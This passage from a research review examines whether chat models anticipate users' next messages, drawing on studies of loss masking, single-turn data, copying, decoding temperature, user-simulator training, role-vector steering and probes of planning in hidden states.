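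Successes can also mislead. The judge accepted a turn in which gpt-oss-120b seemed to be finishing the assistant's chemistry, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test, passed or failed, does not settle whether a model has a capacity. The difference between successes and failures as evidence is therefore one of degree.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, how they use it on a given occasion. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface. Poor control of their hands had hidden what they knew. Psychologists discovered this with a second behavioural test that required less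 movement, without looking inside the infants' heads. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks researchers to apply the same distinction to machines.

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) extend the argument to language models. They define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without reference to human-style knowledge. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always means missing competence. They think researchers usually apply Chomsky's distinction to models only when discounting successes.

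Three kinds of obstacle can hide a model's competence. One is an extra demand in the task. A model may do worse when asked which sentence is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", than when researchers compare the probabilities it gives to the two. Another is too little computation before the answer. The last is interference. In networks trained on modular arithmetic, memorised answers can interfere with a general method that the network has already learned. Qwen's copying of the prompt could also be interference, though we cannot tell from the user-turn experiments.

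If language models have a competence in Chomsky's sense, *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests locating it in the probabilities they assign to text and treating prompted behaviour as performance. For user turns, one could check whether a model gives a higher probability to the reply a user sent than to a reply from another conversation. This would still be behavioural evidence, but it would not require the model to write anything and would avoid much of the difficulty with step 2.

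*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word is awkward for a language model, but it helps describe what is odd about these failures. When gpt-oss-120b writes under the user header that its answer has few enough steps, it is still doing the assistant's job rather than making a poor attempt at a user's reply.

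### An earlier case: SimpleToM

Shekkizhar and colleagues compare their results with *SimpleToM* (2024), a test of how well models reason about other people's minds. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues built it from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside it in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question has two answers, so guessing would get 50%.

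The researchers also tried a reminder, which put the model's own answer about Mary's awareness into the prompt before the later questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Behaviour, with reminder | Judgement | Judgement, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 82.8 | 15.3 | 42.2 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 89.5 | 10.0 | 25.8 |
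| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 96.9 | 24.9 | 84.1 |

All three models nearly always identified the character as unaware, yet they often predicted her behaviour as if she knew. GPT-5, the newest model in the revised paper, scored 98.5%, 64.4% and 40.0% on the three questions without a reminder. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised its behaviour score only to 62.8%, a much smaller gain than the reminder produced. In one published example, its reasoning discussed a venomous snake hidden in a toolbox at length without mentioning that the neighbour could not have known about it.

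A tester who had asked only the behaviour question might have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o could not work out what Mary knew. Concluding from a missing follow-up that a model does not anticipate the user is the same kind of inference. The comparison therefore supports the concession in Appendix F more than it supports the claims that anticipation is absent.

*SimpleToM* also has direct evidence that the models can make the relevant inference, because it asks them to make it. The user-turn study has no such evidence, since a correct answer to an arithmetic problem doesn't show whether the model can predict the reader's response. The study could test this by asking the assistant what the user is likely to say next. In *SimpleToM*, the reminder often helped a great deal, but GPT-4o and Llama still misjudged most of the behaviour with it, so some of their failures may involve more than failing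 to use the right fact.

### Latent or absent?

Shekkizhar and colleagues call interaction awareness latent in the Qwen and GLM models, but they say the gpt-oss models have not learned it "at any probability" on GSM8K and IFBench.

The softmax function gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible user turn has some chance of appearing. The difference between latent and absent therefore has to be a threshold, and the paper does not set one. At the 95% confidence level, gpt-oss-120b's single accepted turn on GSM8K at temperature 1 is compatible with an average rate of up to about 0.4%. Qwen3.5-27B's rate was no higher than that at temperature 0.3, so a researcher who had not tried higher temperatures would have had no reason to call its awareness latent.

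The truncation test is a bigger difficulty. Cutting off the end of each GSM8K answer raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate to 24.2%, with the same weights and problems. The paper cites such results as evidence that interaction awareness is "latent and can be surfaced", which is hard to reconcile with its account of gpt-oss two subsections earlier.

They could reply that a truncated answer is a new context, and that they claimed absence only for complete answers. That would be consistent, but their claim would then be about which situations bring out a reaction, not whether the model is capable of one. A more serious doubt is whether the model was reacting at all or just finishing the interrupted answer.

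The added-question test on IFBench is a partial check because it left the answer whole. It raised gpt-oss-120b's follow-up rate to 25.7%, which completing a broken-off answer cannot explain. However, the added question invites a comment, so the result shows that the model can respond to an answer as the user when asked to, but not that it anticipates what a user would say without being asked.

For Qwen and GLM, the sampled follow-ups already rule out complete absence.

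The claims about default behaviour still hold. Under greedy decoding, with a bare user header and no instructions, these models seldom react to a benchmark answer, and neither accuracy nor size predicts which of them will. Anyone who has models talk to themselves in this format should not expect a larger one to make a better partner. But the experiment never measured what the weights encode, so it does not support the claims that the awareness is absent or that the weights do not encode the user's reaction. Whether the models anticipate the user's reaction to complete answers to school maths problems remains an open question.

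### When a failure should count

However, the claim that a model knows something but does not show it explains none of the results if its defenders can blame every failure on the format, the prompt or the decoding, because the claim is then compatible with any result.

Firestone gives examples of failures that do count as evidence of a missing ability. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but this may only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because signing removed the obvious obstacle, it was safer to conclude that the ability was missing. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks learned to solve many visual puzzles but stayed at or near chance on whether two shapes were the same. The networks had only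 two answers to choose from, so a restricted set of labels could not explain this failure.

The same approach would work for user turns. Anyone who thinks an obstacle is hiding the model's ability to anticipate the user should name the obstacle in advance, remove it, and accept the result. If the problem is the missing instruction, telling Qwen3.5-27B to reply as the user should make it comment on the answer instead of copying GSM8K prompts. If the problem is the header, the model should do better when it predicts the user's reply within an ordinary assistant turn. The change must not give away the expected reply, which is a weakness of prompts that ask for an opinion.

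One failed remedy does not show that a model lacks an ability. Truncation left Qwen3.5-27B's follow-up rate flat, but sampling produced follow-ups on more than a fifth of the same problems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends varying the presentation of a task while keeping its logical form fixed, which gives a profile of successes and failures instead of a single score. In its tests on ordering items, step-by-step reasoning and further training both helped but left substantial failures. Failures that persist across such changes are much better evidence of a missing ability than any number of failures in one format. If a model still showed no grasp of the user's reply after several fair attempts to elicit it, and its activations held no information about that reply, there would be good reason to suspect that it does not anticipate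 the user.

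## How could a model represent a conversation and still write something else?

A chat model could represent what a user wants, and even how the user is likely to respond, without this showing in what it writes after a user header. Developers train chat models to write the assistant's turns, and several features of that training could leave the user turns they write poorly connected to what they represent. Experiments or simple mathematics support some of these explanations, while others are conjectures. Outsiders cannot check any of them directly for the 11 models in the user-turn study, because their post-training data is not public.

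### Training that skips the user's words

Fine-tuning on example conversations usually minimises this loss:

L = −Σ m(t) · log p(x(t) | earlier tokens)

Here x(t) is token number t, and m(t) is a mask that equals 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained their Tülu models this way, counting only the tokens between an assistant header and the next user header. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) uses the same formula and also masks the results that software tools return to the model. Lambert describes two common versions for longer conversations, one that counts all the assistant's turns and one that counts only the last.

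Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, the assistant answers "Paris", and the user replies "Thanks". The loss includes the model's error on "Paris" and the marker that ends the answer. The loss is the same whether the model gave "Thanks" a probability of 0.9 or 0.0001, so this stage of training never directly corrects the model's predictions of what users write.

Training still shapes the hidden states at the user's tokens, because the assistant's answer depends on them. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the training signal as a double sum:

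∇L = Σ(j) Σ(i ≤ j) ∇(i) ℓ(j)

Here ℓ(j) is the error in the prediction made at position j, and the gradient ∇(i) measures how that error would change if the computation at position i changed slightly. Masking deletes every term in which position j predicts a user token, but keeps the terms in which i is a user position and j belongs to a later answer.

Wu and his co-authors trained networks with and without these signals from later positions to see how much the signals matter. In an artificial task, a small network sometimes had to add up the sines of ten earlier numbers. With ordinary training, it computed each sine as soon as the number arrived, although the result was of no use at that position. Its error was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on how often the task required the sum. Without the signals, the error was between 0.97 and 1.26, the error from always answering zero. On ordinary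 text, Wu and colleagues found much less of this preparation in small models like GPT-2, where the features that help with the next word mostly help with later words too. Preparation became more important with scale and was no longer negligible in Pythia-2.8B. These experiments show that the mechanism exists, but none of them used a mask, so they don't show how much masked fine-tuning relies on it.

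Masking can therefore explain why a model represents a user's request well but writes one badly. It less easily explains why a model would represent the user's *next* message. In a long conversation, the assistant's later turns can draw on what the user actually said, so masked training does little to encourage forecasts of the user's messages. If chat models do represent such forecasts, these more likely come from pretraining, where the text includes dialogues and the model is trained to predict every token, or from rewards that depend on how a conversation goes.

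Masking is not universal either. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), a Llama model fine-tuned on 30,000 synthetic examples scored 39.4 on average when the loss included the prompts and 38.7 when it did not. The researchers kept the prompts in. The difference is small, but it is one reason not to assume that Qwen, OpenAI and Z.ai all masked the user's words.

A bigger problem with masking as a complete explanation is that models can write good user messages when the header comes at the very start of a conversation. Xu and colleagues report that their method of collecting such messages works even on models whose developers masked the user's words, and they suspect that the models memorise some of what users typically ask. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, confirmed that memorisation happens. They gave the open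 model OLMo 2 13B only the opening of its chat format, let it write, and found that many of the results closely matched text in its published fine-tuning data.

Barbero and colleagues also found that a model trained by reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word. Training had made many of the questions more likely, in some cases raising their probability from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. Reinforcement learning rewards the answers, so there is no obvious reason for it to make the questions more likely, and the researchers do not know why it does.

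A model can learn what users write even when the training objective does not require it. The mask also applies equally to a user's first and second messages, so it alone cannot explain why a model writes a plausible first message but fails to write a plausible second one after an answer.

### Data in which users speak only once

The training data could explain that difference. If every conversation in it consists of one question and one answer, a user header appears only at the beginning and a new question always follows it, so the data contains no examples of a user reacting to an answer.

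Much of the open training data is like this. Of the 12 instruction datasets that Wang and colleagues examined in 2023, nine averaged 1.0 rounds per conversation. In *Fixing It in Post*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) compared two newer collections of about a million examples each. In Tulu 3's fine-tuning data, 95% of the conversations have a single turn, and almost no maths conversations have more than one. In SmolTalk, 70% have several turns, including some about maths. The makers of Qwen, gpt-oss and GLM may have used data similar to either collection, or to neither.

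Shekkizhar and colleagues regard this explanation as compatible with their own account, because a model that never saw a follow-up in training would not have learned to write one. Their evidence is the rise in follow-ups after they trained Qwen3.5-2B on multi-turn conversations, though they had no single-turn comparison. A more direct test is within reach. Djuhera and colleagues have already fine-tuned the same two base models on Tulu and on SmolTalk, but they measured only the quality of the answers. Running the user-turn test on those models would show whether the one trained on longer conversations reacts more often. (The two datasets also differ in topics and style, so even this would not isolate the number of turns.)

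One difficulty with the single-turn explanation is that it is hard to reconcile with masking. If the loss ignores everything the user writes, the model isn't directly trained to predict that a new question follows a user header. It would have to learn this either through the same poorly understood process by which models memorise training questions, or in an earlier stage of training without a mask. The second possibility is plausible. Barbero's team note that developers increasingly add this kind of data before post-training, and they found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to memorise a fine-tuning example if similar ones had appeared in earlier stages.

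The second difficulty is that the tested models rarely wrote a new question after a user header. A model that had learned to expect one after every user header should do so, but the Qwen models mostly repeated the question they had just answered.

### What the end of an answer signals

Chat formats close each turn with a special marker, and a model may learn to treat the marker after an answer as the end of the whole conversation. This would be easy to learn in a format like Tülu, which in Lambert's example closes the assistant's answer with an end-of-text marker. To get OLMo 2 to start a new conversation, Barbero's team gave it an end-of-text marker followed by a user header. In a format like this, a model that attends mainly to the last few tokens would have little to distinguish a user header after an answer from the start of a new conversation. This is a conjecture, and the models in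 the user-turn study use other formats.

Shekkizhar and colleagues argue that the format cannot be the only cause. The Qwen3.5 models share a template, yet their greedy follow-up rates differ across sizes and datasets. The gpt-oss models also use role headers and react more often on GPQA. Truncating an answer or adding a question to it changed the results a lot for gpt-oss and GLM but hardly at all for Qwen.

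This rules out the shared template alone determining the outcome, but the template could still have a strong influence. Almost all the greedy rates in the Qwen family are close to zero, as one would expect if the template pushed every model towards starting again, and most of the variation comes from the 9B and 397B models. Models can also learn different habits from the same template if their developers trained them on different conversations.

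The researchers consider a related possibility that some model families learned to treat a user header as the start of an independent query, while others learned to treat it as a continuation. They cannot rule this out without the training data. They interpret the higher rates in held-out conversations as a sign that richer context helps, but that comparison provides little evidence about the header itself.

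### Copying the earlier question

None of this explains why Qwen3.5-27B repeats a question character for character. One conjecture is that it copies from the context. The user header that the software adds after the answer has already appeared once, directly before the original question. A mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and predicts whatever came next would produce the question's first word. Each copied word would then lengthen the match and make the next word easier to predict, until the end of the question.

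Interpretability researchers have found attention heads, called induction heads, that do roughly this. They help models continue repeated names, phrases and patterns. It is not known whether they cause the restatements.

The conjecture accounts for exact repetition and the scarcity of new questions. It also explains why adding a question to the end of the answer rarely changed what Qwen3.5-27B wrote, because the text to copy comes before the answer and stays the same. In a conversation with several user turns, different messages have followed the same header, so there is no single continuation to copy. That might be one reason follow-ups are more common in the held-out conversations.

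Copying alone cannot explain why the Qwen models restated the question so often, because the gpt-oss and GLM models also had a repeated header in their context but restated the question far less often. Copying is also not limited to models trained as assistants. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained UserLM-8b specifically to write as a user. The model occasionally repeated one of its earlier messages word for word, and they had to filter these repeats out of their simulations.

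Researchers could test the conjecture by switching off the heads that attend from the new header to the original question. If it is right, restatements should become rarer. A simpler test would be to put an unrelated exchange before the question and check whether the model copies that exchange's opening instead.

### One likely reply and many unlikely ones

Even if a model gives most of its probability to follow-ups, greedy decoding may never produce one. Suppose each whole reply is a single choice, and a model gives a probability of 0.40 to restating the question and 0.02 to each of thirty different follow-ups. The follow-ups have a combined probability of 0.60, so sampling at temperature 1 produces one 60% of the time. Greedy decoding always picks the restatement because it is the most probable single reply.

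Lower temperatures favour the restatement. Dividing the logits by T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling, so at temperature 0.5 the probabilities are squared:

- restatement: 0.40² = 0.16
- follow-ups: 30 × 0.02² = 0.012
- chance of a follow-up: 0.012 / (0.16 + 0.012) ≈ 7%

At temperature 0.3 the chance is only about 0.1%.

Real models choose one token at a time, and this can reverse the result. If the thirty follow-ups all begin with different words, the figures above still hold. If they all begin with "Thanks", that word has a probability of 0.60, and the first word of the restatement has 0.40. Greedy decoding then picks "Thanks" and writes a follow-up every time. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a follow-up is 69%, not 7%. The result depends on how the probability divides where the replies diverge. Copying would make this division worse for follow-ups,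 because there is only one way to repeat a question exactly but many ways to react to an answer.

The arithmetic is certain, and the temperature experiments show that something similar happens in some of the models, including Qwen3.5-27B. But the example assumes a higher follow-up rate than the experiments found, since no model reached 50% on any dataset. Greedy decoding hides many of the follow-ups, but it doesn't explain why the models give most of their probability to other text.

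### Training towards an assistant character

Post-training also gives a model a helpful, thorough character that is ready to solve any problem it is given. That character may persist even when the header marks the turn as the user's. In an example from Barbero and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was given only a user header. It began "Okay, so I need to figure out the value of the expression" and went on to work through a problem about nested square roots. The prompt contained no earlier answer to continue and no question to copy, so neither can explain why the model wrote like an assistant.

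The best evidence on what happens when developers train a model for the user's role comes from Naous and colleagues. They trained Llama base models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, named UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b, to write the user's messages in 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT from the WildChat dataset. They made one training example for each user message and one for the end of each conversation, where the model had to produce a special token for leaving. GPT-4o wrote a general description of the user's goal in each conversation, which the model received as its instruction.

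They first measured perplexity on real users' messages. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, so a model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a dataset not used in training, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4 when it was given the user's goal. Llama3-8b-Instruct, an assistant model of the same size, had a perplexity of 36.3.

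The next comparison was with assistants that had detailed instructions to behave like users. All figures are out of 100.

| Test | GPT-4o | Llama3-8b-Instruct | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of words in first messages | 74.4 | 81.3 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the goal (lower is better) | 7.7 | 24.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation when the real user did (F1 score) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 63.5 | – |
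| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the text | 3.3 | 0.2 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 63.3 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the user's goal | 71.0 | 78.1 | 94.7 | – |

The test of staying in role is the closest to the failures in the user-turn study. The user asks a multiple-choice question, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer, and the model has to write the user's next message. A person who asked because they didn't know the answer would not then supply it. GPT-4o tried to answer in about 61% of cases, despite its instructions, and UserLM-8b in 6%. GPT-4o is a better assistant than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-4o-mini was better at playing the user, staying in role 80.2% of the time. By contrast, the larger UserLM-8b did better than UserLM-1b on all six tests.

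Assistant training does not seem to simply erase a model's knowledge of users. Without a description of the goal, the Llama 8B base model had a perplexity of 98.3 on WildChat users' messages, while the assistant made from it had 26.2. Post-training therefore made real users' words easier to predict, perhaps partly because the base model was unfamiliar with the chat format. But it also seems to leave habits that are hard to remove. When Naous and colleagues trained a user model from the 8B assistant instead of the base model, its perplexity on PRISM was 27.3, much worse than UserLM-8b's. They suspect that the synthetic text in assistant training is too unlike what people write.

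Even so, an assistant can become a useful model of users. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the user messages in WildChat, then used it to simulate users while training a smaller assistant by reinforcement learning. They trained a second copy of the assistant with the same Qwen model, this time instructed to play a user but not fine-tuned to do so. In a study with 283 people, participants preferred the first assistant to the untrained original 58% of the time. They preferred the second to the original 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Larger fine-tuned simulators produced better assistants, but Suh and colleagues found no such gain from larger role-playing simulators.

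These experiments show that the choice of training target greatly affects how well a model writes as a user. They leave open whether the original assistants already represented users' reactions but failed to express them, because a model can learn a great deal from hundreds of thousands of real conversations.

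## What do a model's activations reveal about the user's side of a conversation?

Researchers can examine an ordinary assistant's activations to find out what it already represents about users. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in a chat model's hidden states that makes its messages shorter, more casual and less complete, as users' messages tend to be. The experiments mainly used Qwen3.5-9B, one of the 11 models in the user-turn study. The result concerns how users behave in general, which is easier to represent than what a particular user will say next.

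### A vector for the user's role

Developers often test AI agents on simulated users. These tend to cooperate until the task is done, while real people get confused, lose trust and leave, so the tests overrate the agents. Jeong and colleagues looked for the source of this "assistant bias" in the activations.

They took 720 conversations between people and chatbots from a public collection, 30 from each of 24 types such as programming and translation. For each conversation, Qwen3.5-9B wrote a one-paragraph reflection from the user's perspective and another from the assistant's. A second model discarded reflections that did not fit the role. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the first token of each remaining reflection and averaged the differences:

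v(ℓ) = (1/|D|) Σ [h(ℓ, d, user) − h(ℓ, d, assistant)]

Here D is the set of conversations, d is one of them, and h(ℓ, d, user) is the hidden state at layer ℓ as the model begins the user's reflection. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so subtracting one from the other removes much of the topic-specific content, and averaging removes most of the rest. The result, v, is the user role vector.

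To steer the model, the researchers add this vector to its hidden states while it writes:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The bars denote a vector's length, so at α = 0.3 the added vector is 30% as long as the hidden state. The researchers add it at one layer, to every token of the prompt and the reply. A negative α pushes the hidden state towards the assistant's role.

The two reflection prompts differ only in the role they name. The vector therefore captures how the model responds to an instruction to take the user's perspective, which may differ from anything that arises unprompted in a conversation. The reflections also don't sound much like users. After a chat about congratulating a graduate, the model, writing as the user, said that a sample message "effectively captures the emotional weight of the moment".

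### The effect on style

In the first steering test, the model wrote a request to an assistant for each of 100 goals. The prompt did not tell it to sound like a user. GPT-5 mini scored the requests from 1 to 5 on brevity, informality and pacing, where a high pacing score means that the message holds details back instead of giving them all at once. These are the results for layer 11:

| Steering | Brevity | Informality | Pacing | Mean |
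|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the user (α = 0.3) | 3.52 | 3.66 | 4.12 | 3.76 |
| None | 1.66 | 1.02 | 1.86 | 1.51 |
| Towards the assistant | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.05 |

When the goal was to assemble flat-pack furniture, steering the model towards the user made it begin, "Hi, I need help assembling a piece of flat-pack furniture." Steering it the other way made it write a paragraph about checking the parts against the diagram and tightening the fasteners. Steering had the strongest effect at layers 11 to 13, where it had a larger effect than telling the model to write like a real person.

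Human ratings showed the same trend. Thirty people rated 200 of the requests, and their mean score rose from 2.23 without steering to 3.77 at α = 0.3. The size of the effect is less certain. Elsewhere in the paper, the automatic judge's mean for the same layer and strength is about 3.4, and the informality score varies most. The judge scored the steered messages 1.50 for informality in the sample that people also rated, but 3.66 in the main test.

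Some of the improvement may also come from copying the goal's wording. As α rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the share of a message that matched this wording rose from about 30% to 63%. Naous and colleagues found that real users copy much less than models do, but none of the judge's three scales penalises copying.

Jeong and colleagues also compared the user vector with directions for 20 traits typical of assistants. Most pointed away from it, especially "accommodating", "rational" and "cooperative", though the similarities were modest in size. A few, such as "patient" and "deferential", pointed towards it.

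### The effect on predictions about users

A model that represents users well should also predict their behaviour better. Jeong and colleagues tested this on 735 real conversations of eight turns each. After each turn, the model predicted whether the user would continue or leave. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B in per cent. The last two columns separate conversations where the user got what they wanted from those where the assistant failed, for instance by misunderstanding the request.

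| Steering strength | Predicted to leave | Exact turn right | Predicted to leave: user satisfied | Predicted to leave: assistant failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.4 | 4.4 | 27.0 | 51.8 |
| 0.1 | 52.2 | 5.4 | 34.0 | 55.0 |
| 0.2 | 55.8 | 5.9 | 41.0 | 58.2 |
| 0.3 | 66.8 | 4.4 | 56.0 | 68.5 |

The researchers interpret their results generously when they say that moderate steering recovers realistic disengagement. Every user in the sample stayed for all eight turns, and the strongest steering did not change the share of exact predictions, so nearly all the extra departures the model predicted were too early. Steering also made the model less sensitive to whether users had a reason to leave, raising its predictions of departure by 29 points for satisfied users and 17 points for users whom the assistant had failed.

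A test with simulated maths students gave a similar result. The model played a confused student, and a judge compared each conversation with a real student's conversation about the same problem. Steering raised the overall similarity from 2.61 to 2.73 out of 5. All of the gain came from writing style, while the score for how the student interacted with the tutor stayed at 3.13. A prompt that described the particular student, gave the length of their messages and asked the model to reason first helped far more than steering towards users in general. It reached 3.50 without any steering.

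The next table shows how often the students' messages contained four kinds of behaviour, in per cent.

| Behaviour | Real students | No steering | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7 | 39.4 | 57.2 |
| Misunderstanding | 21.5 | 3.6 | 18.9 |
| Mistake | 9.7 | 12.7 | 24.7 |
| Clarification question | 37.1 | 75.1 | 73.2 |

Jeong and colleagues report that strong steering exaggerates these behaviours by an average of 17.9 percentage points relative to real students. The unsteered model was already about 7 points above real students, mainly because it asked twice as many questions, so steering added only about 11. Steering also brought the rate of misunderstandings much closer to that of real students. The bigger problem is that it made the simulated students more alike. When the prompt described a student's habits, the version that expressed them least was most often the most strongly steered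 one.

### Reading the direction without steering

The researchers also measured how far the model's hidden states point in the user's direction when it plays a user without steering. Across 3,150 tutoring conversations, this activation correlated at 0.43 with overall similarity to the real student. Controlling for message length lowered the correlation to 0.31, which corresponds to about 10% of the variation in similarity. For interaction style it was only 0.15. These figures pool conversations from seven prompts, so differences between the prompts may explain part of the relationship.

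In a separate set of 95 longer simulated conversations, the activation declined as the conversation went on, with all four prompts. This fits the common observation that simulators drift back towards writing like the assistant. But a low activation does not always mean an unrealistic user. Detailed instructions in the prompt about how the user writes lowered the activation, even though similar descriptions had made the simulated maths students much more realistic.

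Qwen3.5-9B has a representation of the user's manner, and changing that representation changes what the model writes. Nobody has reported whether steering would raise the follow-up rate that Shekkizhar and colleagues measured, so we don't know whether the model uses this representation when it is given only a user header. The vector is an average over hundreds of unrelated conversations, so it cannot contain a forecast of any particular reply. A forecast would have to be in the parts of the hidden state that the averaging removes.

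### Signs of text the model has not written yet

Hidden states can carry information about text that has not yet been written, at least when the model will write that text itself. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, gave Llama-3.1-8B multiple-choice questions and had it write an explanation before each answer. They trained linear probes on the hidden state of the last prompt token to predict which option the model would choose. The probes beat chance on all eight datasets and reached 88% on ARC, a set of science questions.

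The researchers then used a probe's prediction only when its confidence passed a threshold that had given at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples. In those cases, the software skipped the explanation. Across 27 classification datasets, this cut computation by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. Similar probes predicted refusals. They made confident predictions for about 83% of the prompts in a set of harmful and harmless requests, and over 90% of those predictions were right. The probes could not predict whether the model would answer a question wrongly, and they did slightly worse when the outputs were longer.

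A probe could predict a model's final answer before the model has worked it out. The question may contain cues that make one option likely, while the model may still need the written steps to reach it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found evidence for this explanation by testing probes throughout the written reasoning on 12 kinds of task. On common-sense and general-knowledge questions, early hidden states gave some indication of the final answer, but predictions from these states were less accurate than the same model's answers when it had to reply immediately.

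On tasks that need many steps, the probe found no early signal of the answer. One such task was to determine whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. In a model trained for these tasks, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit, and 0.97 after the last one. Qwen3-32B showed the same jump. Xu and colleagues also tried to predict the exact words of the reasoning. In their specially trained model, the probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time only for the next two tokens, except on tasks with very regular reasoning.

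### How far ahead models plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts an internal representation as a plan only if it causes the model both to produce a particular later word or concept and to write a context that suits that word. Being able to predict a later word from a hidden state does not show that the model is planning it.

The simplest example is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun that follows. In Qwen3-14B, researchers found internal features that represent "accountant" before the model writes the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and strengthening them in cases where a model had failed made it more likely. The smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a".

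Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a line ending in "grab it", represented "rabbit" before it wrote the second line and built the line to lead up to that word. Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they steered the larger models towards a different rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it fit the new rhyme no better than the original words did.

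Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, used couplets to separate what a probe can decode from what a model uses. If the first line ends in "fright", a probe can often predict the coming rhyme, such as "night", from the hidden state at the line break. This signal grew with model size in all three model families they tested. They then replaced that hidden state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. At the most effective layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, even though the rhyme was decodable at the line break, because they still relied on the last word of the first line.

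In a similar case involving ordinary prose, Hanna and Ameisen gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second one that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last prompt token predicted fairly well which of four common animals would appear. The researchers then replaced that token's hidden states, at every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases.

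Planning also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small networks on artificial tasks and measured how much information the processing of the prompt shared with the networks' states at later tokens. When the networks had to continue sentences from an invented grammar, the shared information fell to about a fifth of its initial value after ten tokens. When they had to find a path between two points, it stayed high for the later steps. Some problems had two correct paths, and the hidden states also held information about the one the model did not write. They held 7.6 times as much information about that path as about a decoy on short problems, and 1.5 times as much on longer ones. A model can therefore represent a good continuation that never appears in its output.

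The evidence suggests that models plan only a short distance ahead in ordinary text. Ma and Rui's probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only word frequencies. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports a similarly steep decline with distance when models generate random samples, although prediction improved as more of the model's own output was in the context. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion parameters. Larger models may plan further ahead, since planning increased with model size in several of the experiments.

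### The user's next message

The closest evidence on users' own words comes from speech models. In *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering*, Chang, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied models that can listen and talk at the same time. They multiplied hidden states from intermediate layers by the unembedding matrix to see which words those layers favoured. While the model silently listened to a user ask about renewable energy, its intermediate layers predicted some of the user's next words. When the user said "their pros and cons", the layers favoured "own" and "pros" after "their", and "cons" after "pros and".

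Chang and colleagues also found that this focus on the user's speech matters for comprehension. When the user interrupted the model, its intermediate layers took about 0.6 seconds to switch back to predicting the user. Adding a vector for the listening state at the moment of interruption helped one model answer 45% of interruptions correctly, up from 28%. But these predictions concern the next word or sound of a turn the user has already begun. They faded soon after the user stopped talking, when the model turned to its own reply, and they do not show that the model anticipated what the user would say after that reply.

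Researchers who want a text model to predict the user's next message usually have it write out the prediction, which provides behavioural evidence. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant drafts an answer, writes the reply it expects from the user, and revises the draft if a classifier labels that reply unsatisfied. *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (2026) also uses written predictions, including whether the next message will be a statement, a request or a question.

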